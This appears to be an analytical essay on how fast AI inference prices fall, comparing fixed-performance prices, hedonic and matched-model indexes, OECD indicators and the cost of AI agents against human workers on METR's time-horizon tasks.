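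Costs fell at different rates in different subjects. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of the report, puts the decline at 7- to 10-fold a year for game puzzles and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. Its example is GPQA Diamond, on which OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75% at an average cost of about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored just as well for $0.0004 a question.

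Roodman and Bye calculate that the price per question fell 725-fold. Over 18 months, that is about 80-fold a year, far faster than the average of 13-fold. At the average rate, the price would have fallen about 47-fold, to roughly two-thirds of a cent.

The average also includes long flat stretches. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) reports that costs on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026. A company that budgeted for a steady 47% fall each quarter would have been wrong for most of that period.

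The detailed data begin in 2023. Roodman and Bye say the same rate seems to go back to November 2021, but they call the earlier evidence coarser, and TechSpot reports that it relies partly on extrapolation. Roodman and Bye also caution against treating the numbers as exact, since benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what customers pay for AI. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, published by the software company CatalystNeuro in August 2026, estimates a faster decline. Using Artificial Analysis's measurements of cost per task, it estimates that a given level of ability cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year earlier.

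A reader of Roodman and Bye's summary objected that investors cover the AI companies' losses, so part of the fall in price may reflect subsidies instead of cheaper technology. Subsidies can lower prices a great deal, but they make prices fall faster only if they grow as a share of cost. If costs fell fivefold a year while prices fell 13-fold, the share of the cost that customers pay would drop by 62% after one year and 85% after two. Investors could not keep that up for long, so subsidies are unlikely to explain most of a trend that has lasted three years.

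### Prices fell faster at harder levels

Gundlach and colleagues also sorted models into bands by their GPQA score and fitted a separate trend to the cheapest models in each band. The cost fell 31-fold a year in the highest band and 1.7-fold in the lowest. Epoch AI's earlier data show a similar pattern on several benchmarks. The table below gives the annual rates from Epoch AI's fitted lines for two of them, GPQA Diamond and Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one.

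| Bar to clear | First and last price per million tokens | Months covered | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, 33% (GPT-4) | $37.50 to $0.12 | 21 | 40-fold |
| GPQA, 50% (GPT-4 Turbo) | $15.00 to $0.12 | 13 | 47-fold |
| GPQA, 53% (GPT-4o) | $7.50 to $0.12 | 7 | 900-fold |
| GPQA, 56% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | $6.00 to $0.18 | 8 | 250-fold |
| Arena, 1106 (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | $2.00 to $0.07 | 19 | 10-fold |
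| Arena, 1186 (GPT-4) | $37.50 to $0.07 | 19 | 77-fold |
| Arena, 1256 (GPT-4 Turbo) | $15.00 to $0.13 | 11 | 240-fold |
| Arena, 1285 (GPT-4o) | $7.50 to $0.18 | 9 | 180-fold |

When prices fall faster for hard questions than for easy ones, the price gap between them narrows. Suppose a question at the level of Gundlach's top band costs 100 times as much as one at the level of the bottom band. After a year at the rates above, it would cost about five and a half times as much as the easier question.

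The gap between the two prices cannot keep closing at that speed. Under the threshold method, any model that clears a high bar also clears every lower one, so an easy level can never cost more than a hard one. Once the two prices meet, any further fall in the hard level's price must lower the easy level's price too.

In Epoch AI's price data, the gap between the prices of a 33% and a 50% score on GPQA closed within seven months. In May 2024 the cheapest model that scored 33% cost 13 cents per million tokens, and the cheapest that scored 50% cost $7.50, about 58 times as much. In December Phi 4 scored 53% for 12 cents, which was then the lowest price for a score of 33%, 50% or 53%.

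The steep part of the curve had moved up to higher scores. On the day Microsoft released Phi 4, the cheapest model that scored at least 56% cost $2.19, which was 18 times the price of Phi 4 for three more percentage points. Eight weeks later, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 62% for 18 cents. Prices per token therefore looked much like Korinek and Suh's flat line, but ended in a steep slope instead of a cliff, and the slope kept moving towards harder questions. In GATE, Epoch AI's model of automation, costs also rise most steeply near the frontier and fall fastest there. But the price of hard levels might fall quickly for other reasons.

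### Younger levels fall faster

AI systems reach harder levels of performance later, so at any date those levels have been achievable for less time. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of achieving a given score falls fastest when the score is new, by 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter two years later. These rates equal 75-fold and 4.7-fold declines a year. If the decline slows smoothly over those two years, the cost falls about 37-fold in the first year and about 9-fold in the second.

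A researcher who compared a new hard level with an older easy one would then find a large difference in how fast prices fall, even if difficulty had no effect. The 37-fold fall in a level's first year is close to the 31-fold rate in Gundlach's top band. But age probably does not fully explain the lowest band's 1.7-fold rate, which is well below even the 4.7-fold that Roodman and Bye find for two-year-old levels.

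One way to remove the effect of age is to compare levels the same length of time after a model first reached them. Over twelve months, the easier level got cheaper faster, as the price of scoring 33% on GPQA fell 75-fold after GPT-4 reached it and the price of scoring 50% fell sevenfold after GPT-4 Turbo did. Over the first seven months, though, the price of the 53% level fell 62-fold and the price of the 33% level did not fall. With so few levels, the release date of one cheap model can determine which level seems to get cheaper faster.

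Comparisons between benchmarks don't clearly show costs falling faster on harder tasks either. On Erol and colleagues' measure, costs fell faster on MATH-500 than on the harder AIME. Costs on FrontierMath, which is harder still, barely moved for a long stretch. So there is fairly good evidence that prices fall fastest near the frontier, but only weak evidence that difficulty itself speeds up the fall once a performance level's age is taken into account.

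### Shrinking profit margins

The first developer to reach a level of performance can charge well above cost because it has no competitors. Roodman and Bye suggest this as one reason prices drop so fast at the start. Suppose a developer sells a new capability at five times what it costs to serve, and competitors force the price down to cost within a year. A 31-fold fall in price would then correspond to only about a sixfold fall in cost.

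Competition should keep the prices of open-weight models close to cost, so they offer a test of whether falling prices reflect falling costs. On AIME, the price of reaching a given score fell 11.7-fold a year among all best-value models but only 4.7-fold among open-weight ones. On GPQA the difference was small, 5.3-fold against 4.6-fold. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*, an analysis of prices from Artificial Analysis, also finds that open-weight prices fell much less than prices overall, and at more similar rates across quality levels.

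Falling margins therefore probably explain some of the faster price decline at harder levels. Gundlach and colleagues suspect this for GPQA scores between 40% and 60%, where prices dropped suddenly but open-weight prices did not. However, they also find faster declines at higher scores among open-weight models alone, so margins don't explain all of it.

### Tuning to the benchmark

A model can score higher on a benchmark than its general ability warrants if its training data include the benchmark's questions or many similar ones. Researchers call training on the benchmark's own questions contamination. The threshold method is especially vulnerable to this problem because it picks the cheapest model that scores above the threshold. A small model trained on the test questions is more likely to be picked than an equally small one that wasn't.

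A single model can affect many results. Phi 4 is the last and cheapest entry for nine of the 21 bars in Epoch AI's 2025 data. If its GPQA score overstated its ability, the 900-fold figure would be far too high. Replacing Phi 4 with DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which later set the price at 56%, gives about 150-fold a year at GPT-4o's level.

*The Price of Intelligence* directly checks the effect of benchmark contamination, though on a price index for the whole market, which falls more slowly than most of these series. Removing the benchmarks that showed signs of contamination left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with an agreement of 0.998, but changed the estimated trend in prices by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6. The price trend depends on how much better one model is than another, which a ranking doesn't record. If a new cheap model's lead over an old one shrinks,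 the ranking stays the same but buyers get less extra quality for their money.

Leaked test questions are unlikely to be the main reason that higher levels of performance got cheaper faster, because the pattern also appears on Chatbot Arena, where users type in their own questions and developers have no fixed set to train on. The price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo's rating there fell about 10-fold a year, and the price of matching GPT-4 Turbo's fell about 240-fold a year. Developers can still adjust a model's style to please voters, and the prices are per token, so they don't account for changes in the length of answers.

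## What price indexes show about the whole market

The fixed-performance price is the lowest price available at a given level of performance, and most buyers don't get that price every month. A price index averages prices across all the models on sale, or all the models people buy. Statisticians need one to work out how much of the growth in AI spending reflects growth in what the money buys. Most indexes of AI prices fall far more slowly than the fixed-performance price, and one common type hardly falls at all.

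### Matched-model and hedonic indexes

A matched-model index averages the monthly changes in the prices of products already on sale. A new product joins the average only in its second month, because in its first month it has no earlier price to compare. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics treats software this way in the consumer price index, according to *The Price of Intelligence*.

A hedonic index estimates price change at constant quality. The statistician fits one equation to all the prices:

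ln p = α + β × θ + δₜ

Here p is a model's price, θ is its measured quality, and β is how much more a better model costs than a worse one on sale at the same time. δₜ is the general price level in month t after adjusting for quality, and its changes make up the index.

Suppose three models come out a year apart. Each always costs $10 per million tokens, and each is one point higher in quality than the last. Among other models on sale, an extra point of quality usually doubles the price.

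| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (quality 1) | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Model B (quality 2) | not yet on sale | $10 | $10 |
| Model C (quality 3) | not yet on sale | not yet on sale | $10 |
| Average quality on sale | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Matched-model index | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Hedonic index | 100 | 71 | 50 |

The matched-model index stays at 100 because no model's price changed. The hedonic index halves because the average model in Year 3 still costs $10 even though it is one point better, which would normally double the price.

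The hedonic result depends heavily on what a point of quality costs. If an extra point added only 20% to the price, the index would fall to 83 instead of 50. The index also counts extra quality as a saving for everyone, but someone who needs only model A's quality still pays $10 in Year 3, so the fixed-performance price at that level hasn't fallen.

### The market since January 2025

*The Price of Intelligence* applies both methods to text and code models. It collects 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and measures quality on a single capability scale, fitted to 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks. The scale uses a technique from educational testing that estimates pupils' ability and the tests' difficulty together, so models scored on different benchmarks can be compared. Only 500 models have both a price and a capability estimate.

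From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index fell 7% a year and the hedonic index fell about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%). The average posted price of the models on sale rose slightly over the same period, so the whole fall in quality-adjusted price came from better models, as in the three-model example.

The index fell in a few large steps, with half of the fall coming in February and September 2025. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini entered the data in February, and GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano in September. Models already on sale contributed almost nothing to the fall in either month. In the first seven months of 2026, the index rose an estimated 5%, with an interval from a 17% fall to a 32% rise.

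A rate based on so few jumps is sensitive to the dates chosen. Starting one month later lowers the annual fall from 40% to 35%. The paper's first version reported 52% because it included August 2026, the only month whose prices came from live websites instead of archived pages. Nearly all the listings changed when the source did, but the 203 models priced in both July and August had a median price change of zero. The revised version therefore stops in July.

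It also withdraws an earlier result about the price per completed task. That price relies on token counts measured once, in the summer of 2026, and applied to every earlier month. One version of the calculation gives a rise of 36% a year and another a fall of 38%, and every interval includes zero change. The data therefore don't show whether completed tasks became cheaper at constant quality.

### Errors in measuring capability

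Model capability is estimated with error, and the size of the fall in the hedonic price index depends on how the statistician handles that error. The simplest approach treats each estimate as exact. Another, called regression calibration, pulls uncertain estimates towards the average for models that appeared at the same time. The approach chosen before the analysis draws 20 plausible values for each model from its benchmark scores and averages the results. This tends to understate the link between price and capability.

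The estimates also depend on the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones. Six of them behaved differently for models released in different years, which is a sign of contamination. The table shows the annual fall in the price per token with and without those six, and gives 95% intervals in brackets.

| Treatment of error | All ten benchmarks | Without the six suspect ones |
|---|---|---|
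| Plausible values | 40% (10% to 59%) | 29% (19% rise to 55% fall) |
| Regression calibration | 53% (35% to 66%) | 30% (0% to 51%) |
| Estimates treated as exact | 59% (45% to 70%) | 32% (4% to 51%) |

Dropping the six benchmarks barely changes the estimated improvement in the models on sale. It mainly lowers β, the price of quality. If we treat the estimates as exact, a model one standard deviation more capable costs about 2.7 times as much with all ten benchmarks and 1.6 times as much without the six.

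β is also a measure of how steeply the price per token rises with capability at a single date. With all ten benchmarks, one standard deviation multiplied the price by 3.5 in early 2025 and by only 1.9 in mid-2026, so capability seemed to be getting relatively cheaper. Without the six it multiplied the price by 1.3 at first and 1.6 later, so the curve got steeper. This is weak evidence for either direction, because it turns on six benchmarks of doubtful quality.

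In the preliminary draft *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) avoid hedonic methods because they think AI improves in leaps that don't fit a fixed list of product features. They divide each leading model's price by its capability score and find that this adjusted price falls 38.5% a year, compared with 24.5% for the token price alone. But this result depends on where the capability scale starts. On their scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, a 15% improvement. If the scale had started 100 points higher, the scores would be 30 and 50, a 67% improvement. A hedonic regression doesn't have this problem because it uses only the differences between scores.

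### What buyers paid

An index of posted prices gives an unused model as much weight as a popular one unless the statistician adjusts for usage. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, weight each model by the tokens people bought. Their data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from almost every major developer, and cover 358 model versions from February 2024 to October 2026.

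Their hedonic index holds constant a model's capability, speed, the amount of text it can take in at once, whether it is a reasoning model and whether it is open-weight. It falls 71% a year, so the price halves in less than seven months. Their matched-model index falls 14% a year if every version counts equally, but rises about 11% if heavily used versions count for more. The rise comes from two popular models, because Google raised the introductory price of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek raised that of DeepSeek V4 Flash.

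The average price people paid per token fell only 17% a year. Zhang and colleagues attribute this fall to buyers moving to cheaper capability. But buyers took most of the improvement by moving to much better models, so the average price fell far less than the quality-adjusted price. If the average price falls to 83% of its old level and the price at constant quality falls to 29%, the average token is worth about 2.9 times as much at market prices as it was a year earlier.

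OpenRouter's customers are mostly software developers who can switch models by changing a line of code. They don't include large companies with negotiated contracts, and Zhang and colleagues expect companies that have tested a model inside their own systems to switch more slowly. The quality-adjusted price these companies pay may therefore fall more slowly.

### The OECD's indicators

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, publishes its own price index. In *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets*, André, Bétin and colleagues (2025) collected the catalogue prices of about 60 cloud providers and found that quality-adjusted prices had fallen 80% in two years. Their index covered image and sound models as well as text models. The OECD's 2026 update, *Artificial Intelligence markets*, reports that quality-adjusted prices for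 language models alone fell nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or by about half each year.

The OECD's *AIKoD data* give each text model a single price, a weighted average in which the input token price counts three times as much as the output token price. A model priced at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens therefore has a price of $4. The OECD adjusts the output price for the hidden reasoning tokens that customers pay for. When several providers sell the same model, the OECD uses their average price, whereas Gundlach's team used the lowest.

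André and colleagues also track an "AI Economic Frontier", the set of models with the best price for their performance each month. On average, cheaper and better models replaced 30% of that set every month, so a buyer who wanted to stay on the frontier would have had to reconsider their choice of model often.

### Large price differences at the same capability

The average and lowest prices for a given capability are far apart, whereas they would be close together if every buyer switched to the cheapest adequate model. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, compared the prices of 152 models in December 2025 with their scores on the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis's combination of eight benchmarks. At almost any score, the most expensive models cost up to 100 times as much as the cheapest.

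Capability scores explained only about 10% of the variation in prices. A model that scored one point higher cost about 4% more on average, so a 30-point gap came with roughly a threefold difference in price. At a single date, the price of a token rises with capability, but a buyer's choice among equally capable models can affect the price much more.

The biggest factor was whether a model was open-weight. Open-weight models cost 87% less than closed models with the same score and similar features, but they handled only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the index may not measure some things closed models do better, or that buyers worry about privacy, support and reputation. If closed models are better, some of the hundredfold gap is a quality difference that benchmarks don't measure.

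Prices of closed models also rarely change after launch. Weighted by use, closed models changed price in 0.9% of weeks, compared with 10.5% for open-weight models. New closed models often launch at their predecessor's price. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet cost the same. This pattern is close to the three-model example and explains why matched-model indexes barely move.

Spending patterns on OpenRouter in 2025 agree with Zhang's results. The average input price stayed near $1 per million tokens and the average output price moved between $2 and $4, while the Intelligence Index score of the model behind the median token rose from 0.30 to 0.44. Over about two years, the lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4 fell roughly a thousandfold. Most buyers used neither the cheapest model nor the best. At the end of the year, nine tokens in ten came from models that scored about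 0.6 or less, while the best model scored above 0.7.

### Why the estimates differ so much

The fastest estimated price decline for the whole market is based on the cheapest models. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) sorts the models on OpenRouter into capability tiers, takes the lowest price in each tier and averages the monthly changes. On this measure, the price per token falls 97% a year, or 35-fold. Responses to benchmark questions also grew about 2.2 times longer each year, and adjusting for this reduces the annual decline to 94%, or 16-fold.

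| Estimate | What it follows | Period | Fall per year | Times cheaper per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Price of Intelligence*, matched models | Models already on sale | January 2025 to July 2026 | 7% | 1.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues, average price | The average token bought | February 2024 to October 2026 | 17% | 1.2 |
| *The Price of Intelligence*, hedonic | All models, counted equally | January 2025 to July 2026 | 40% | 1.7 |
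| OECD | Language models, adjusted for quality | January 2024 to April 2026 | about 50% | 2 |
| Zhang and colleagues, hedonic | Models weighted by use | February 2024 to October 2026 | 71% | 3.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Best-value models at a given score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 80% to 90% | 5 to 10 |
| Roodman and Emberson | Cheapest way to reach a given score | 2023 to mid-2026 | 92% | 13 |
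| Korinek and McKelvey | Cheapest model in each tier | 2023 to 2025 | 94% | 16 |

Much of the spread comes from which models each index counts. Suppose ten equally good models each cost $10 and an eleventh arrives at $1. The lowest price falls 90%. The geometric average that a hedonic index uses falls 19%, and if a tenth of all tokens move to the new model, the average price paid falls 9%.

A price index that tracks the cheapest model does not always fall fast. *The Price of Intelligence* also tracked the price of the cheapest model above each of two fixed capability levels, the median and the top quarter of models on sale in January 2025. Those prices fell 37% and 57% a year, respectively. Korinek and McKelvey add each new level the month after it appears. Roodman and Emberson found that prices fall fastest when a level is new, so a series that keeps adding new levels will probably fall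 faster than one that follows old levels.

Weighting by use probably explains most of the gap between the two hedonic estimates, 40% and 71%. Different dates don't seem to explain it, because an unweighted index in *The Price of Intelligence* for February 2024 to July 2026 falls only 23% a year. Among 56 models with usage data for 2025, weighting by tokens raised the annual fall from 86% to 95%. This is a small sample from one year, but it suggests that quality-adjusted prices fell fastest among the models people used most.

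The period covered matters more for the thirteenfold estimate, which includes both the steep price cuts of 2023 and the spring of 2026, when the unweighted hedonic index was flat. None of the market-wide hedonic estimates in the table covers the 2023 cuts.

Measuring the price of tokens instead of tasks can raise or lower an estimate of how far prices have fallen. Roodman and Emberson look for the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token budget that reaches a given score. If a new model needs half as many tokens at the same token price, their price halves, but an index of token prices doesn't change. Longer answers have the opposite effect, as in Korinek and McKelvey's correction from 35-fold to 16-fold. The task prices in *The Price of Intelligence* can't settle the matter because they cover only 14 of the 87 models on Roodman and Emberson's cost frontier.

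All of these figures rely mainly on list prices. Large customers often negotiate discounts that no public source records, but discounts make prices fall faster only if they grow. If the average discount rose from 10% to 30% in a year, a 40% fall in list prices would become a 53% fall in prices paid. With the same fall in list prices, prices paid would fall thirteenfold only if customers who began the year paying full price ended it with an 87% discount. Negotiated prices are therefore unlikely to explain much of the gap.

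Errors in measuring capability are also too small to explain it. Depending on those errors, the unweighted hedonic estimate of the price decline ranges from 29% to 59% a year, or 1.4-fold to 2.4-fold.

### Which figure to use

The matched-model figure of 7% a year applies to a company that keeps using the same model, which should expect its token price to stay roughly the same. If the company changed models about as often as OpenRouter's customers do, it might pay 17% less per token each year while getting much better models.

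The five- to thirteenfold declines apply to a buyer whose needs stay fixed and who always switches to the cheapest model that meets them. They are the best guide to how soon a capability that only one expensive system has will be cheap enough for others to buy. They don't measure how quickly buyers take advantage of lower prices, and the hundredfold price differences at the same capability suggest that many don't.

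The hedonic index is the closest fit for a national statistician who wants to know how much more AI the economy produces, and the choice of index greatly affects the estimate. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that US spending on AI computing grew about 2.4-fold a year in 2024 and 2025. Combined with their 16-fold annual price decline, this implies that the output of AI inference grew about 39-fold a year. If prices had fallen 40% a year, the same growth in spending would imply a fourfold annual rise in output, and the matched-model figure would imply a 2.6-fold rise. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that their figure is right only if higher benchmark scores translate into economic value.

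None of these indexes reliably measures the cost of a long task done by an AI agent. The OECD warns that agents use many more tokens per task than chatbots do, so the cost of using AI may rise even as token prices fall. With token prices falling 40% a year, a task costs the same each year if the agent uses about 1.7 times as many tokens on it as the year before.

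## What agent tests show about longer tasks

Researchers measure the cost of longer work directly by giving an agent and a skilled person the same task and comparing what each costs. Most of their data come from METR, the organisation that defined the time horizon. A horizon is a length of time and doesn't include cost, and researchers disagree about how much money it takes to reach a given horizon.

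### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's test suite contains over a hundred software tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the result of each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then has an AI agent attempt every task six times, up to a limit on tokens and time, and fits a curve to the results:

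probability of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes, h is the 50% time horizon, and β determines how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is 4 hours and β is 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Under Ord's constant failure rate, it would succeed on only about 6% of the 16-hour tasks.

The success rate near the horizon is an average over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

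The people METR hires are new to each project, so they probably take longer than someone who does similar work every day. This makes AI look cheaper relative to human labor than it is. If the usual worker needs half as long as METR's contractor, the true ratio of AI cost to human cost is twice the measured one.

### Current horizons

Horizons have grown quickly since GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, about 12 hours. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's suite had few tasks long enough to challenge it. METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

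METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026 with a new suite that includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing the news site The Information, that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months. The same models still do worse than people on open-ended work that depends on judgement.

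The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if METR's human times were all too long or too short by as much as individual people typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. A cost ratio would be wrong by the same factor, since human time sets the human cost.

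Human time is also an uneven measure of how hard a task is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate the difficulty of tasks of each length. Estimated difficulty barely rises between two and 30 minutes of human time and then climbs steadily, so AI developers can get from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute to five-hour tasks. Horizons also vary by type of work, and METR (2026) reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, where the agent works from what is on a screen, than for software. Cost ratios from METR's suite therefore apply mainly to software work with clear goals.

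### Ord's estimate of hourly cost

An employer gains little from a longer horizon if the agent costs more than the person. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord tried to work out the "hourly" cost of AI agents. He defined this as the cost of running a model on a task at the model's 50% horizon, divided by the length of that horizon in human hours. If running a model on a task costs $10 and the task takes a person two hours, the hourly cost is $5, however long the model runs.

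Ord calculated the hourly cost from a chart that METR published with its evaluation of GPT-5. He didn't use METR's total spending on each model because METR wants to know the best a model can do, so it often keeps spending well after performance has stopped improving. The chart shows the horizon H(B) that each model reaches if no run may cost more than B dollars, which makes the hourly cost B/H(B). The hourly cost is lowest where a 1% increase in B raises H by exactly 1%, and Ord calls this the model's sweet spot. Beyond it, the same increase raises H by less and less, and he places the "saturation point" where it raises H by only 0.1%.

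An invented model shows the pattern:

| Spending limit per task | Horizon | Cost per human hour |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 30 minutes | $4.00 |
| $4 | 1 hour 20 minutes | $3.00 |
| $8 | 2 hours | $4.00 |
| $16 | 2 hours 30 minutes | $6.40 |
| $32 | 2 hours 36 minutes | $12.31 |

The sweet spot is near $4 and the saturation point is above $16. The last doubling of the limit adds six minutes to the horizon and nearly doubles the hourly cost.

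These are Ord's readings for real models and for METR's human engineers:

| Worker | Where on the curve | Cost per human hour |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Start of its final plateau | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute tasks | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 2-hour tasks | $120 |
| o3 | Sweet spot | $40 |
| o3 | Full horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 |
| Human software engineer | At best | $120 |

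Models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour, both at their sweet spots and at their saturation points. Ord found "moderate evidence" that hourly costs were rising exponentially and that some models already cost about as much as people. If so, part of the growth in horizons came from spending more on each task, and the gap between the tasks AI can do economically and those it can do at any price would keep widening.

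Ord had doubts about the highest figures. METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's models from o1's prices, and o1 is an older and expensive model, so the true costs of o3 and GPT-5 could be several times lower. A similar METR chart that measures tokens instead of dollars shows a smaller gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the others. Ord also looked at only a handful of models, and he compared cost with horizon but not with release date.

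### The cost of individual runs

METR also publishes data on individual runs, including the tokens each run used and what a person would cost for the same task. A 2026 reply to Ord uses these data to calculate cost ratios directly. It multiplies each run's tokens by the model's price on OpenRouter, and covers each model's successful runs on tasks from about 20% shorter to 30% longer than its horizon.

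The median cost ratio of these runs is about 3% for recent frontier models, and it hasn't risen as horizons grew from minutes to hours. For an engineer who earns $120 an hour, 3% is $3.60 per hour of the engineer's time. Longer tasks have lower cost ratios than shorter ones among a single model's successes. This doesn't prove that agents become more efficient on long tasks, because a model may succeed only on the long tasks that happen to be cheap.

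The reply also includes a test of whether higher spending drives the growth in horizons. It calculates an "affordable" horizon, the longest task for which

P(success) × P(cost is under the cap, given success) ≥ 50%

The cap on an agent's spending is a fixed fraction of what a person would cost. At 1/32, for example, an agent may spend up to $30 on an eight-hour task that would cost $960 in wages. The horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, both with no cap and with caps of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. If agents had reached longer horizons mainly by spending more for each hour the task would take a person, the horizon would have grown more slowly with a cap than without one.

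### Why the two estimates disagree

Ord's B is a limit on what any run may cost, and most successful runs cost much less. To reach a model's full horizon, the limit must be high enough to cover its most expensive successes, which are usually on tasks much longer than the horizon. Ord divides this limit by the horizon rather than by the length of those longer tasks.

Suppose a model costs $2 for each hour a task would take a human, and has a horizon of two hours. It also solves a few 16-hour tasks, at $32 each. With a limit of $4 per task, these long tasks count as failures and the fitted horizon drops below two hours. Restoring the two-hour horizon requires a $32 limit. Ord's method then divides $32 by two hours to get $16 an hour, eight times the model's actual cost.

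GPT-5's runs show the same effect. Its successes on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29, but it needed a spending limit of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range. Most of the gain from raising the limit above $10 came from successes on tasks of four to 16 hours. Across several models, Ord's method gives $5 to $59 an hour, which is 9 to 64 times the median for successful runs near the horizon. Because this error varies so much between models, it can also create a false trend.

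Another problem with the 3% figure is that it covers only successful runs. At the horizon there is about one failure for each success, so if failures and successes cost the same, the true ratio is 6%. Failures often cost more. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) found that the median failed attempt at a mathematics problem used about 2.5 times as many tokens as the median success. At that rate the ratio would be about 10%. In METR's data, adding the failures raised the median ratio for OpenAI's early reasoning models (o1-preview, o1 and o3) but changed it little for most of the others.

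Ord's limit can also provide an upper bound on GPT-5's cost per success. If half of all runs on a 90-minute task failed, and every failed run continued until it had spent $10, each success would cost $11.29. A person would cost $180, so GPT-5 would still cost only about 6% as much. Checking which runs succeeded would add to GPT-5's cost.

The other two weaknesses are in the token prices and the agent software. METR's data give the total number of tokens without separating input from output, so the reply assumes half of each. Most of the tokens agents use are input tokens, which are cheaper, so this assumption probably overstates the agents' cost. METR also used different agent software for different models, which can change how many tokens a model uses. These software differences could hide a rising trend only if they changed costs several-fold and in step with the growth of horizons. The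 run-level data are therefore better evidence than Ord's chart that the cost ratio has stayed flat, but they are much less reliable about whether it is 3% or 10%.

### Larger tasks and inference scaling

The dollar cost of agent runs can rise without any rise in the ratio of agent cost to human cost. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, separates two reasons why a run might use more computation. The agent may be doing a bigger task, which would also take a person longer, or it may be using more computation relative to what a person would cost. Redwood Research uses the term "inference scaling" only for the second case.

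Suppose an old model does a one-hour task for $3, which is 2.5% of the $120 a person would cost. If a new model does a four-hour task for $12, it costs four times as much as the old one, but still 2.5% of the person's $480. If it needs $240 for the four-hour task, it costs 50% as much as the person. Developers can keep extending task length indefinitely if this percentage stays constant, but if it keeps rising, progress ends when the agent costs as much as the person.

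At a ratio of 3%, spending per task can rise only about 33-fold before the agent loses its cost advantage. Redwood Research suggests that in some areas where answers are easy to check, eight times as much computation might double the horizon. At that rate, a 33-fold increase would make the horizon a little over three times as long. Horizons that double every 3.6 months grow that much in about six months.

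Redwood Research expected that most progress in 2025 came from models completing larger tasks at a steady ratio of AI cost to human cost, but its graphs illustrate the idea with made-up data. It thought the models that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad were probably an exception, since they used far more computation relative to human cost. The run-level data support its view of software tasks.

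Later growth in horizons is weaker evidence for the same view. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January 2026 update, found that horizons grew about tenfold a year in 2024 and 2025, up from about threefold before. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, because developers would soon run out of room to scale up the newer kinds of training or, if Ord was right, inference. The doubling time in November 2026 was 3.6 months, which is still about tenfold growth a year. If growth had depended on a rising cost ratio, it should have slowed by then, unless developers still had a lot of room to spend more.

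### Whether tokens grow faster than human time

Another way to measure the difficulty curve is to see how many tokens each success takes as tasks get longer. At a workshop in September 2025, the mathematician Timothy Gowers suggested that AI systems search for proofs less selectively than mathematicians do, so their costs should grow faster as proofs get longer. Holmes and Schmitt tested a version of this idea on 50 problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve with short programs. They fitted

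tokens per correct answer = a × (human time)^b

to 3,840 attempts by AI systems, and counted the tokens from failed attempts too. If b is above 1, the token cost rises faster than human time.

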